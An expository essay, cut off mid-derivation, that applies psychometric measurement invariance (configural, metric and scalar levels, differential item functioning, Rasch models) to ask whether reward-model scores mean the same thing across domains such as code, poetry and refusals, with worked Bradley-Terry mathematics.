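# Do Reward Models Measure the Same Thing Across Different Tasks?

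## Reward models and measurement invariance

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer to it and returns a single number grading the answer. AI developers build reward models from human or automated judgments and use them to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to choose among answers a language model has already written. The same reward model often grades answers as different as computer code, medical advice, refusals of dangerous requests, and poems.

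In psychology, a test has measurement invariance when people with the same amount of whatever it measures get the same scores, apart from chance, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists check for this before comparing, say, the depression scores of girls and boys. The same concern applies to comparing a reward model's scores across tasks. If a piece of code and a poem both score 3, it is not obvious that they are equally good, or even that "equally good" has a meaning when comparing code with poetry.

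### From preference pairs to a single score

Developers first built reward models of language for a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow a user's instructions, then collect preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. They use preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like better.

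Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the better answer. The label may come from a paid annotator, another language model, or a check against a known solution. Some projects collect rankings instead. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. With either method, both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so annotators don't compare answers from different tasks, such as a sonnet and a sorting function.

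To turn pairs into scores, developers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength p, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the combined strength:

P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Writing each strength as p = exp(r), where the score r can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the form that reward models use:

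P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The log-odds that A wins are therefore the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, A has an even chance of winning. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, a two-point lead 88%, and a three-point lead 95%.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which converts the network's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. During training it scores both answers in a pair, and the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

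loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, so minimising it over all pairs is ordinary maximum likelihood. It is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two, which leads to a much larger correction. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, and since both answers share a prompt, the constant can even vary from one prompt to the next.

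The term "reward model" also covers outcome reward models, which estimate the probability that a solution ends in the right answer, and process reward models, which grade each step of the reasoning. Some developers instead prompt a general language model to act as judge. The question of invariance is most pressing for Bradley-Terry reward models, which give a whole answer one number on a scale with no natural zero.

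In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the objective in one line. The new model π should maximise

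average score of π's answers − τ × KL(π, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and τ sets the price of moving. The exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one answer scores τ points more than another, its odds against that other answer go up by a factor of e, about 2.7. So the size of a gap in scores matters in training, and not merely its sign.

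Picking the best of several answers, called best-of-N sampling, is simpler. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores affects which answer is chosen. Developers also use the same ranking to select good answers for further training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) applied best-of-N sampling in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, with N = 16 and 113 reward models, on tasks that ranged from school mathematics to programming.

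Malik and colleagues describe the number that a reward model returns as "proportional to (some aspects of) the quality of the input text". Their benchmark tests the same reward models in six domains, and those aspects change from one domain to the next, so each model has to express correctness, obedience and caution on a single scale. When a prompt asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27, 73 and 80 degrees, a good answer works out that it is acute and scalene. When a prompt asks for the root meaning of the word "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence, a good answer includes the emojis as requested. When a prompt asks for detailed instructions for a homemade tattoo gun, the benchmark counts the refusal as the good answer and three helpful guides as the bad ones.

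### Constructs, latent traits and items

Psychologists have long had to deal with quantities of this sort. Nobody can observe depression, or arithmetical ability, directly. What a researcher has is a set of answers to questions, and the assumption that something unobserved lies behind them. The property that a test is built to measure is its construct. The unobserved amount of it that a person has is the latent trait, and each question is an item, or indicator. Cole and Lacey (2023), in *Algorithms for Measurement Invariance Testing*, an introduction for developmental psychologists, set out the usual model of how the two connect:

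score = offset + slope × trait + error

The offset is the expected score for a person whose trait is zero. The slope, which psychologists call the "loading", is how much the expected score rises for each extra unit of the trait. Items with steeper slopes are more informative, and an item with a slope of zero is useless. The error is everything else that affected this person's answer. For yes-or-no items, the offset and slope give the log-odds of a "yes", which the logistic function converts to a probability, as it does in the Bradley-Terry formula.

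Annotation also has a measurement model, though its users seldom write it down. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list its assumptions: each annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling the labels recovers the signal. They doubt the first two. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, so one label covers different constructs. Checking whether annotators are consistent will not expose the problem, because a person who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can be perfectly consistent. The groups in this example are people, but they could also be tasks, since a single annotator could take "better" to mean "runs without errors" for code and "moving" for a poem.

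The modern definition of invariance comes from a 1993 article by the psychometrician William Meredith. Thissen, in *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis*, traces it to a 1989 paper by Gideon Mellenbergh. For an observed score X it reads

F(X | trait, group) = F(X | trait)

where F is the cumulative distribution function and the bar means "given". Once the trait is known, in other words, knowing the group as well tells one nothing more about the score. The condition does not require the groups to score alike. Girls may score higher than boys on average and the test may still be invariant, provided that a girl and a boy with the same trait face the same distribution of scores.

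### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

The usual levels of invariance follow from putting the linear model into this definition. Let the offset and the slope differ between two groups, 0 and 1, and subtract the expected score in group 0 from the expected score in group 1 for people who have the same trait t:

gap(t) = (offset₁ − offset₀) + (slope₁ − slope₀) × t

Invariance requires this gap to be zero at every value of t, which can only happen if both brackets are zero.

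The subtraction assumes that the same items reflect a single trait t in both groups. This is configural invariance, which requires the same number of traits in each group, with the same items attached to each trait. If a questionnaire measures two traits in one group and three in the other, the formula doesn't apply, and no comparison between the groups makes sense.

Metric invariance also requires equal slopes, which makes the second bracket zero and the gap constant. An extra unit of the trait then raises the score by the same amount in both groups, so score differences within one group can be compared with those within the other. Score levels still can't be compared across groups, because a 10 in one group may correspond to a 12 in the other.

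Scalar invariance also requires equal offsets, which removes the gap. Researchers can compare individuals from different groups, or the groups' averages, only at this level.

Meredith's definition covers the whole distribution of scores, not just the mean, so it also requires errors to have the same spread in each group, which psychologists call strict invariance. Cole and Lacey think full invariance is unlikely in real data and hard to test, and most researchers settle for equal expected scores.

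Sources use the same terms for different levels of invariance. Among the eight that Thissen tabulates, "strong" invariance means equal slopes in one and equal slopes and offsets in others, so it is better to use the terms configural, metric and scalar. Not everyone has wanted the stricter levels. Louis Thurstone, who introduced the distinction between configural and metric invariance in 1947, expected slopes to differ somewhat between populations and thought the common structure was far more important.

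In a second tradition, which grew out of educational testing, researchers examine a test item by item. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people from different groups respond to it differently despite having the same level of the trait. DIF is uniform if the gap is the same at every level of the trait, which in the linear model means unequal offsets. It is non-uniform if the gap changes with the trait level, which means unequal slopes. Cole and Lacey illustrate non-uniform DIF with an imagined survey that uses how often parents drive their children to school as a sign of responsive parenting. In the countryside, more responsive parents might drive their children more often. In a city, devoted parents may walk or take the bus with their children, so the number of drives is a much weaker sign of responsiveness.

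### Impact and bias

A difference between two groups' average scores can have two causes, which can occur together. The groups may differ in the trait being measured, which psychometricians call impact, or the measure may be biased, so that group membership affects the score independently of the trait.

Halpin, in *Part 2* of a workshop on the subject, analyzes a questionnaire on depression in young people. The analysis flagged two of the eight items as working differently for girls and boys. On one of them, "Go to their room and cry", girls had higher expected scores than equally depressed boys. A researcher who relied on the raw answers would mistake some of that difference for a difference in depression.

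Suppose, with invented numbers, that the crying item has a slope of 0.5 for everyone but an offset of 1.0 for girls and 0.6 for boys. If girls and boys are equally depressed on average, the girls' mean on this item will still be 0.4 higher. Now suppose instead that both offsets are 0.6 and that girls really are more depressed, by 0.8 units of the trait. Their mean is again 0.4 higher, since 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With equal slopes, the difference in means is always such a sum:

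difference in means = difference in offsets + slope × difference in average trait

The first term is bias and the second is impact, and the item's own averages can't separate them. The researcher needs other evidence, usually from items that can be trusted to work the same way in both groups, called anchors. When Halpin let the two flagged items work differently for girls and boys and used the rest for the comparison, the estimated difference in depression between the sexes changed.

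### When the groups are domains

Most studies of invariance compare different kinds of people. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, compared areas of application instead, which is closer to the situation of a reward model. They wrote twelve statements with a blank in each, three for each of the AI functions of recognising, predicting, recommending and deciding. Respondents rated how threatening they found, for example, an AI application that recommends some action. For one group the action was granting a loan, for another hiring an applicant and for the third a medical treatment. The study randomly assigned each of 891 respondents from a German online panel to one of the three versions, so the groups were alike on average and a systematic difference in their answers should come from the domain.

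The structure, with four traits and three statements for each, fit tolerably in all three domains. It failed an exact test of fit, as often happens in large samples, but the approximate fit measures were good. The researchers then added one set of equality constraints at a time and tested whether the fit became significantly worse.

| Level | What the model holds equal across domains | Change in χ² (degrees of freedom) | p | Outcome |
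|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Slopes | 26.15 (16) | .052 | Retained |
| Scalar | Slopes and all offsets | 32.64 (16) | .008 | Rejected |
| Partial scalar | Slopes and all offsets but those of one item | 21.31 (14) | .094 | Retained |
| Strict | The same, and the spread of the errors | 123.12 (24) | < .001 | Rejected |

Scalar invariance failed because of one of the three statements on deciding, which was about AI that would "preset" the action. In the raw averages for the other two statements, respondents found AI in medicine less threatening than AI in lending by 0.11 and 0.14 points on the five-point scale. For "preset", the difference was 0.33. Once the model allowed for this, the underlying threat from AI decisions did not differ significantly between medicine and lending. A survey with only the "preset" statement would have suggested that it did. Kieslich and colleagues attribute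 the problem to the lending version of the statement, but the averages suggest the medical version was responsible, since hiring and lending differ by about as much on "preset" as on the other two statements.

Other differences remained after the tests. People found AI that predicts how applicants will turn out 0.92 points more threatening than AI that predicts whether borrowers will default, and they found AI that recognises diseases 1.19 points less threatening than its counterpart in lending. Before the tests, these gaps could have been quirks of the wording. Because the slopes were equal, as were the offsets for all the items involved, the gaps count as impact, meaning that people do find some uses of AI more threatening than others.

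However, the evidence for equal slopes is weak. The p-value of .052 is just above the .05 threshold for rejection, and with about 300 people per domain, the test could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also chose which item to release after seeing where the fit was worst, which favored the partial model.

A smaller result from the same survey may matter more for reward models. Respondents also rated how afraid, frightened and anxious the AI application made them. These three adjectives were the same in every version of the survey, yet they failed the invariance test. The slope for "afraid" differed between domains, and even after the researchers let that slope vary, the fit remained significantly worse (p = .018). Similarly, a reward model uses the same network and weights to score a program and a poem, but that alone doesn't show that its scores measure the same thing in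 both.

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) explain Meredith's definition to machine learning researchers. They conclude that if a test doesn't meet it, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the two groups. For a reward model, a flawed test would mean that its scores favour some domains over others at equal quality. A difference in the construct would mean that code, refusals and poems don't share a single "quality".

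Write q for the latent quality of an answer, and let the domain take the place of the group. The question is then whether

F(score | q, domain) = F(score | q)

and, if the equation fails, at which level. The scores may reflect different properties in different domains. They may reflect the same property but rise faster with it in one domain than in another. Or they may rise equally fast from different starting points, so that an ordinary answer in one domain outscores an excellent one in the next.

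## How the psychometric model fits a reward model

Researchers have matched the people, items and groups in a psychological test to a reward model's prompts, answers and scores in three ways. They have treated the reward model, or a language model doing a similar job, as the test, as a person taking the test, or as an examiner marking it.

| Role of the reward model | What is measured | Trait | What non-invariance would mean |
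|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Answers | Latent quality | Equally good answers from different domains get different scores |
| Examinee | Reward models | Skill at picking the better answer | A preference pair is easier for some models than for others of equal skill |
| Rater | Answers, and the raters themselves | Latent quality, and each rater's severity | The reward model is stricter in some domains than in others |

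### The reward model as instrument

When the reward model is the instrument, answers replace people, domains replace groups, and the trait is latent quality, q.

A reward model gives each answer only one number, so it is a single-item test, which can't separate bias from impact. Researchers need several measurements of each answer to tell them apart.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, obtained them by rewording. They studied language models that developers prompt to grade texts and images. Each judge graded the same material under four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with some synonyms. The versions play the part of items. The probability that answer j gets a score of at least k under version v is

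P(score ≥ k) = σ(slope(v) × (q(j) − threshold(v, k)))

Each version has its own slope and thresholds, but q is a property of the answer and is the same for every version. Choi and colleagues compare this to an exam, whose questions measure students' ability.

Their design can show whether a judge is stable, but not whether it is biased towards one domain. A judge that scores code too highly will do so under all four versions, and the model's estimate of quality will include the excess. To test for invariance across domains, researchers need measurements that don't share the reward model's biases, such as human ratings or checks against known solutions.

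### The reward model as examinee

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, treated models as the people taking the test. They collected the responses of 114 models, six of them reward models, to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. On a preference item, a model is right if it picks the answer that the benchmark labels as better. The probability that a model with ability θ gets an item right is

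P(right) = c + (d − c) × σ(a × (θ − b))

where b is the item's difficulty and a its slope. The floor c allows for guessing, and the ceiling d is the chance that even an arbitrarily strong model would match the label. A low ceiling often means that the label is wrong.

The trait θ, which Land and Bikel call "latent labeling ability", is a property of the reward model, not of the answers. DIF would mean that an item is easier for some models than for others of the same ability. Land and Bikel found what looks like DIF on items whose labels appeared to be wrong. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with those labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have included the benchmark, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

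Land and Bikel also found that reward models do better on preference benchmarks than their own average ability would suggest, and worse on factual ones. This finding describes the models' relative skills, but it doesn't show whether a score of 3 means the same for code as for poetry. Adding ten points to a reward model's score for every coding answer would badly violate scalar invariance, and multiplying every coding score by five would badly violate metric invariance. But the same answer would still win in each pair, so θ would stay the same.

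A reward model's skill at a task does matter when it is very low. If the model picks the better coding answer no more often than chance, its scores are a poor measure of quality within coding prompts, and aligning them with its scores for poems would achieve nothing.

### The reward model as rater

Two examiners can rank essays in the same order and still give very different marks. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) defines severity as a rater's systematic tendency to score low or high relative to a reference. Correlation with human marks doesn't measure severity, because taking 100 points off every essay leaves the correlation unchanged.

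The usual tool for estimating severity is the many-facet Rasch model. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to language models that rated social media comments for hatefulness on a ten-item questionnaire. The log-odds that a rater chooses category k over the category just below it are

trait of the text − difficulty of the item − severity of the rater − threshold for k

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model to news summaries. The trait is the quality of the summary, and criteria such as coherence and fluency replace the questionnaire items.

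To represent domains, the model can let a rater's severity vary from one to the next, which psychometricians call differential rater functioning. One language model in Sunkavalli's study marked one set of essays about as generously as trained humans did, and another set lower by almost a third of the scale. For a reward model the equation becomes

score = slope × q − severity(domain) + error

Severity is the offset with its sign reversed, so this is the same equation as for an instrument. The two approaches differ in the evidence they use. Rater studies compare a reward model with other raters of the same answers, so they can't detect leniency that all the raters share. The Rasch model also has no term for slopes, so if scores rise faster with quality in one domain than in another, the difference shows up only as a poor fit. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that researchers in the Rasch tradition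 treat a poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the construct, rather than loosening the model to fit the data.

To study whether a reward model's scores mean the same thing in every domain, we can treat the model as an instrument or a rater. Treating it as an examinee instead lets us study how well it chooses between responses. The analogy with raters is imperfect because an examiner receives a marking scale that describes each level, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from comparisons and has no such scale.

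### Absolute and relative measurement

Psychometricians have studied measures without a common scale. In *Different Kinds of DIF*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002) imagine that psychologists invented questionnaires before anyone invented the tape measure. To measure height, a psychologist asks people whether they have trouble reaching the upper shelves in a library and whether they agree with the statement "I would do well on a basketball team".

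The basketball item shows DIF. A woman who is 5.8 feet tall pictures a women's team and agrees, while a man of the same height pictures a men's team and disagrees. But a woman and a man who are equally tall for their sex, say one standard deviation above the average, are equally likely to agree. The item measures height well within each sex, but not on a scale that both sexes share.

Borsboom and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of invariance. For a response X, a trait T and a person's relative position W within their own group, they are

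absolute invariance: F(X | T, group) = F(X | T)

relative invariance: F(X | W, group) = F(X | W)

The first is Meredith's definition. The second does not specify how people work out their relative position. For calculations, Borsboom and colleagues use the standardised score z = (t − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the trait in the person's group.

An item can't have both kinds of invariance if the groups differ in mean or spread. In a logistic model the log-odds of agreeing are a × (t − b), where a is the slope and b the difficulty. Substituting t = μ + σz gives

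aσ × (z − (b − μ)/σ)

On the relative scale, the slope is aσ and the difficulty is (b − μ)/σ. If a and b are the same for both groups, the relative slope and difficulty can match only if μ and σ are the same too. Suppose women average 165 cm and men 178 cm, both with a standard deviation of 7 cm, and a person 170 cm tall has a 50% chance of reaching the shelf. The relative difficulty is 0.71 for women and −1.14 for men, so the library item is invariant for absolute height and biased for relative height, while the basketball item is the reverse.

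An item can be biased even if it measures only the intended trait, though bias is often taken as a sign that it measures something else too. The basketball item, for example, measures only height. Relative items can also hide real differences between groups. Borsboom and colleagues imagine an assertiveness questionnaire on which Americans compare themselves with other Americans and Japanese people with other Japanese. Even if Americans are more assertive, the two averages will be about the same. Only absolute items or some outside criterion would reveal the difference.

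### Scores learned within prompts

Reward models learn from much the same kind of comparisons, which rank answers to the same prompt but do not determine each prompt's offset. A score learned this way can fail absolute invariance and still be valid for choosing among answers to one prompt, just as the basketball item is valid among women.

The analogy has limits, however. In the basketball example, people compare themselves with a large group that has a mean and a spread. An answer in a preference dataset is compared with only one or a few other answers to the same prompt. The groups in an invariance test are domains, each of which can contain thousands of prompts. If scores were relative to the prompt, they would not be comparable between two coding prompts or between code and poetry.

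The comparisons also do not produce standardised scores, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every group. The Bradley-Terry loss fixes neither the mean nor the standard deviation, but it does require a given difference in score to mean the same chance of being preferred on every prompt. If all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, their scores will be close together, whereas standardising would spread them out. Scores on different prompts therefore share a unit, although they have no common zero point. That unit still depends on how much annotators agree, and they may agree more readily about whether a program runs than about which poem is better.

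The level may not be arbitrary in practice either. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took 378 prompts with four answers each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and had each of six reward models pick the best 30% of all the answers. The selected answers had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. They then subtracted from each answer's score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt, which leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged. The average rating of the selected answers fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, whereas it should have risen if the differences in level between prompts were only noise. For the three reward models trained only on pairs, it fell by 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33.

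So the scores carry some information about quality across prompts, even though the pairwise loss doesn't require it. One possible reason is that a single network scores every prompt. *Reviving the Classics* (2025), a paper on choosing which comparisons to label, points out that changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning probably won't change which answers are helpful. If the reward varies smoothly from prompt to prompt, comparisons on one prompt also provide information about nearby prompts. Code and poetry prompts are far apart, so this gives less reason to trust score comparisons between them.

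On another dataset, HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the reward models' scores, but almost none of the variance in human ratings. Much of the variation in the models' scores between these prompts must therefore come from something other than quality as the raters saw it.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the models without this information were slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, with 76.1% of pairs right against 75.3%, but the answers they selected across prompts had ratings 0.12 points lower. As with the basketball item, a measure can be better within groups but worse between them.

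Whether a relative score is acceptable depends on its use and on the construct. Borsboom and colleagues defend relative items in personality tests but not in ability tests, because being good at arithmetic doesn't mean being good compared with one's group. Some qualities of answers are also not relative. For example, a program that crashes is bad even if every other attempt at the task was worse.

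### Whether code and poetry share a construct

All of this assumes that answers in different domains can have equal amounts of the same quality q, which is open to doubt. In *Good and Evil* (1956), the philosopher Peter Geach argued that "good" always works like "big" rather than like "red". A red book is a book and is red, but a big flea is big for a flea and not for an animal. In the same way, Geach held, what makes something good depends on what kind of thing it is. Some philosophers reply that "good" can also stand alone. If Geach is right, calling both a sorting function and a sonnet good doesn't imply that they share a property.

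In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to RLHF. They treat annotators' labels as "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, such as how well an answer follows its instructions, and doubt that reward models built on them will generalise to other contexts. They accept a single score for a narrow task such as mathematics homework, where people can say how much correctness matters relative to brevity. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) contrasts reward models with metrics for evaluating translations or summaries. Those metrics usually cover a narrow, defined aspect of quality. A reward model has to cover many tasks and also a particular application's policies, including what the language model should refuse.

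On this view, if no single q applies to both code and poetry, it is meaningless to ask whether a reward model is invariant between them. A researcher could still fit the model and get a number for the difference in offsets, but that number would not correspond to any real quantity.

One reply is that fleas and elephants both have a length that can be compared in millimetres, even though "big" depends on the kind of animal. Similarly, answers could still share a common scale even if "good" depends on the kind of answer, but someone has to specify that scale. Ghafouri and colleagues make a shared understanding of the construct one of their conditions for treating labels as measurements.

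An obvious candidate is what a well-informed user would prefer, but this preference covers only answers to the same prompt. A user who asked for a sonnet has no use for a sorting function. The candidate needs a form that applies across prompts, such as the probability that a well-informed user would accept the answer without changes. One could estimate that probability for a program and for a poem and meaningfully say that the two were equal. However, "well-informed" is not always precise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's preferences can also change through drift or adaptation, without anyone becoming better informed.

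Malik and colleagues count a refusal as the good answer to the tattoo-gun request, but the user who made it would probably prefer the instructions. If quality means what that user would accept, a high score for the refusal is evidence of a bias towards safety. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging general-purpose systems by the ideal of a good assistant, who respects other people's interests and may refuse to do harm. By that standard, the refusal may be a good answer, and then the high score isn't evidence of bias. The same scores can therefore lead to different conclusions about invariance, depending on what quality means.

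Researchers have to state the construct before they run the test, because otherwise they could pick whichever definition of quality makes a reward model look invariant. The hate speech questionnaire that Sachdeva and Boudol used shows how much work this takes. Its designers first described a continuum from supportive speech through insults and dehumanisation to calls for genocide, and then wrote items for different points along it. A comparable scale for answers would have to describe what a program, a poem and a refusal look like at each level of quality.

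## What comparisons can and cannot determine about a score

Training on preference pairs would not fully determine a reward model's score, even if answers in every domain shared a quality q and the developer had unlimited pairs and a network large enough to fit them.

### Offsets

Lambert's remark that the scores for each prompt can shift by their own constant has a one-line proof. Take any reward model r and any function c that depends only on the prompt, and define r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two answers y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt x,

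r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The two models therefore have the same loss on every dataset. Zhao (2026) concludes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. The proof assumes nothing about the annotators or the amount of data. It requires only that the loss depend on score differences and that the two answers in each pair share a prompt.

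Since c can be any function, it can add ten points to the score of every coding answer. This would break scalar invariance, but no number of preference pairs would reveal the change.

We can also draw this as a graph, with a dot for each competitor and a line between any two that someone has compared. Comparisons can determine the scores within a connected cluster of dots, except for one constant that can be added to every score in the cluster. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models, the dots are the language models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites a ranking of 130 models from more than 1.7 million votes. Such data form one cluster, so one harmless constant is left over. In the data for a reward model, the dots are answers, and no line joins answers to different prompts.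 Each prompt therefore has its own free constant, which only comparisons across prompts could remove.

A trained network nevertheless outputs some definite level for each prompt. Part of the explanation lies in its last layer, which computes r = w · h + b, where h is the network's internal state at the end of the answer. If p is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice, the gradients of the loss for one pair are

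with respect to w: −(1 − p) × (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

with respect to b: 0

Plain gradient descent moves the weights w only along differences between paired answers, so a feature that both answers share, such as being written in Python, contributes nothing to that pair's gradient. The constant b is shared by every pair, so it keeps its initial value unless the developer adds a penalty that shrinks it.

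Over many prompts, the differences may cover almost every direction, in which case the data determine w, but the resulting offsets are still extrapolations. If a confident tone helps answers win within prompts, w will reward confidence. If the network also represents programs as more "confident" than poems, programs will score higher, even though no annotator compared the two. Sun and colleagues note that a typical answer takes part in only one comparison, so a reward model has to predict scores from features like these. They show that a network can approximate the true reward up to an additive constant if the reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the features, but comparisons within prompts can't confirm that this holds between code and poetry.

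Random initialisation also affects how a reward model ranks answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks and several network sizes, changing only the random seeds. Within a task and size, the models were about equally accurate on held-out data. Yet on summaries and on chat, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. The limited data had left undetermined even some rankings within a prompt, which are fixed in the proof. More comparisons could reduce this uncertainty but not determine the offsets.

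Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or the minimum of their scores, which is meaningless if each model has its own c(x). They added a small penalty to the loss:

η × (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

For a single pair, the penalty leaves the gap almost unchanged and centres the two scores on zero, so a gap of 2 becomes +1 and −1. This makes different reward models comparable on the same prompt, but it doesn't make different prompts comparable, because two excellent programs and two dreadful poems would both get +1 and −1 if both gaps were 2. The penalty removes the arbitrary constants by making the score relative. As *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out, relative scores make it hard to set a threshold above which an answer counts as acceptable.

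### Slopes and the consistency of labels

Comparisons determine how large the gaps between scores are, because slopes don't cancel when one score is subtracted from another. However, the size of a gap depends on both the difference in quality and the consistency of the labels.

Sun and colleagues spell out one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry model. Each annotator perceives the quality of an answer plus a personal error, and picks the answer that looks better. If the difference between the two errors follows the standard logistic distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the model. "Standard" means that the errors have the same spread for every prompt. Suppose instead that the spread s depends on the domain. Then

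P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ((q₁ − q₂) / s)

and the score gap that best fits the labels is (q₁ − q₂)/s. The slope of the reward model is therefore 1/s, which is steep where annotators are consistent and shallow where they are not.

Imagine two solutions to a mathematics problem and two short stories, with the same gap in quality in each pair. The better solution wins 88% of comparisons and the better story wins 62%. The log-odds are

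mathematics: ln(0.88 / 0.12) = 1.99

creative writing: ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49

The fitted gap is about four times larger in mathematics. Metric invariance fails, even though most annotators preferred the better answer in both domains and the network fitted the labels perfectly. A researcher who knew only the two percentages could not infer the cause, because the labels would be the same if annotators were equally consistent in both domains and the quality gap were four times larger in mathematics.

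The problem is most extreme when a program checks answers against a known solution. The right answer then wins every time, so the log-odds are infinite and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens. The gap stops growing because of regularisation or because training ends, and neither is related to quality.

Statisticians know this problem from other fields. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, studied the promotions of 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Each additional article appeared to raise the odds of promotion by about 8% for men but only 4% for women. In a logistic model, though, a coefficient is the underlying effect divided by the spread of everything the researcher didn't measure:

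fitted coefficient = underlying effect / σ

where σ is now a spread and not the logistic function. If women's careers varied more for unmeasured reasons, all their coefficients would shrink. Allison fitted a model with the same underlying effects for both sexes but different spreads, and estimated the men's spread to be 26% smaller. The data did not reject equal effects (p = .13), and once the spreads could differ, the gap in the payoff from articles was no longer significant.

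To separate effects from spreads, Allison had to assume that at least one effect, called an anchor in psychometrics, was the same in both groups. The ratio of its coefficients in the two groups gives the ratio of the spreads, which can be used to rescale the other coefficients. If someone knew that the two solutions and the two stories were equally far apart, they could multiply every gap in creative writing by 1.99/0.49 and restore metric invariance, but whether they are equally far apart can't be determined from preference pairs.

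Researchers who study consumer choice face the same difficulty when they compare two groups, which may differ in their tastes or only in how randomly they choose. They have models with separate terms for each, but Davis, Burton and Kragt cite a warning by Stephane Hess and John Rose that the two may still be hard to tell apart.

Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, accept the mathematics but argue that most researchers needn't worry about the problem. If the question is who gets promoted, the coefficients describe promotions correctly, whatever the unmeasured causes. The confounding matters only to someone who cares about the unobserved variable behind the outcome. Kuha and Mills give the utilities behind people's choices as an example, and their remedy is to measure such variables better.

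Whether a reward model's score is correct depends on what the score is for. The values 1.99 and 0.49 are both correct as predictions of annotators' choices, but they are misleading if the developer wants a measure of quality. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, and unequal slopes don't change the ranking within a prompt. Their argument applies better to best-of-N sampling than to training, because reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores.

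*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap in closeness was known on each of the 31,854 trials. Consistency, measured as the slope relating that gap to the log-odds of a correct choice, ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another. These differences were between people rather than domains, and judging bars is a different task from judging essays, but equal consistency still seems a poor default assumption. The experiment also gives an example of better measurement, because response times carried information about the size of the gap that a single choice did not. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap.

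### Preferences that no score fits

The argument so far has assumed that some set of scores reproduces the annotators' choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what happens when none does. Take one pair of answers that makes up a share w of the data. Let p be the true probability that the first answer wins and p̂ the probability that the reward model gives it. The pair's contribution to the expected loss is

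−w × [p log p̂ + (1 − p) log(1 − p̂)] = w × H(p) + w × KL(p, p̂)

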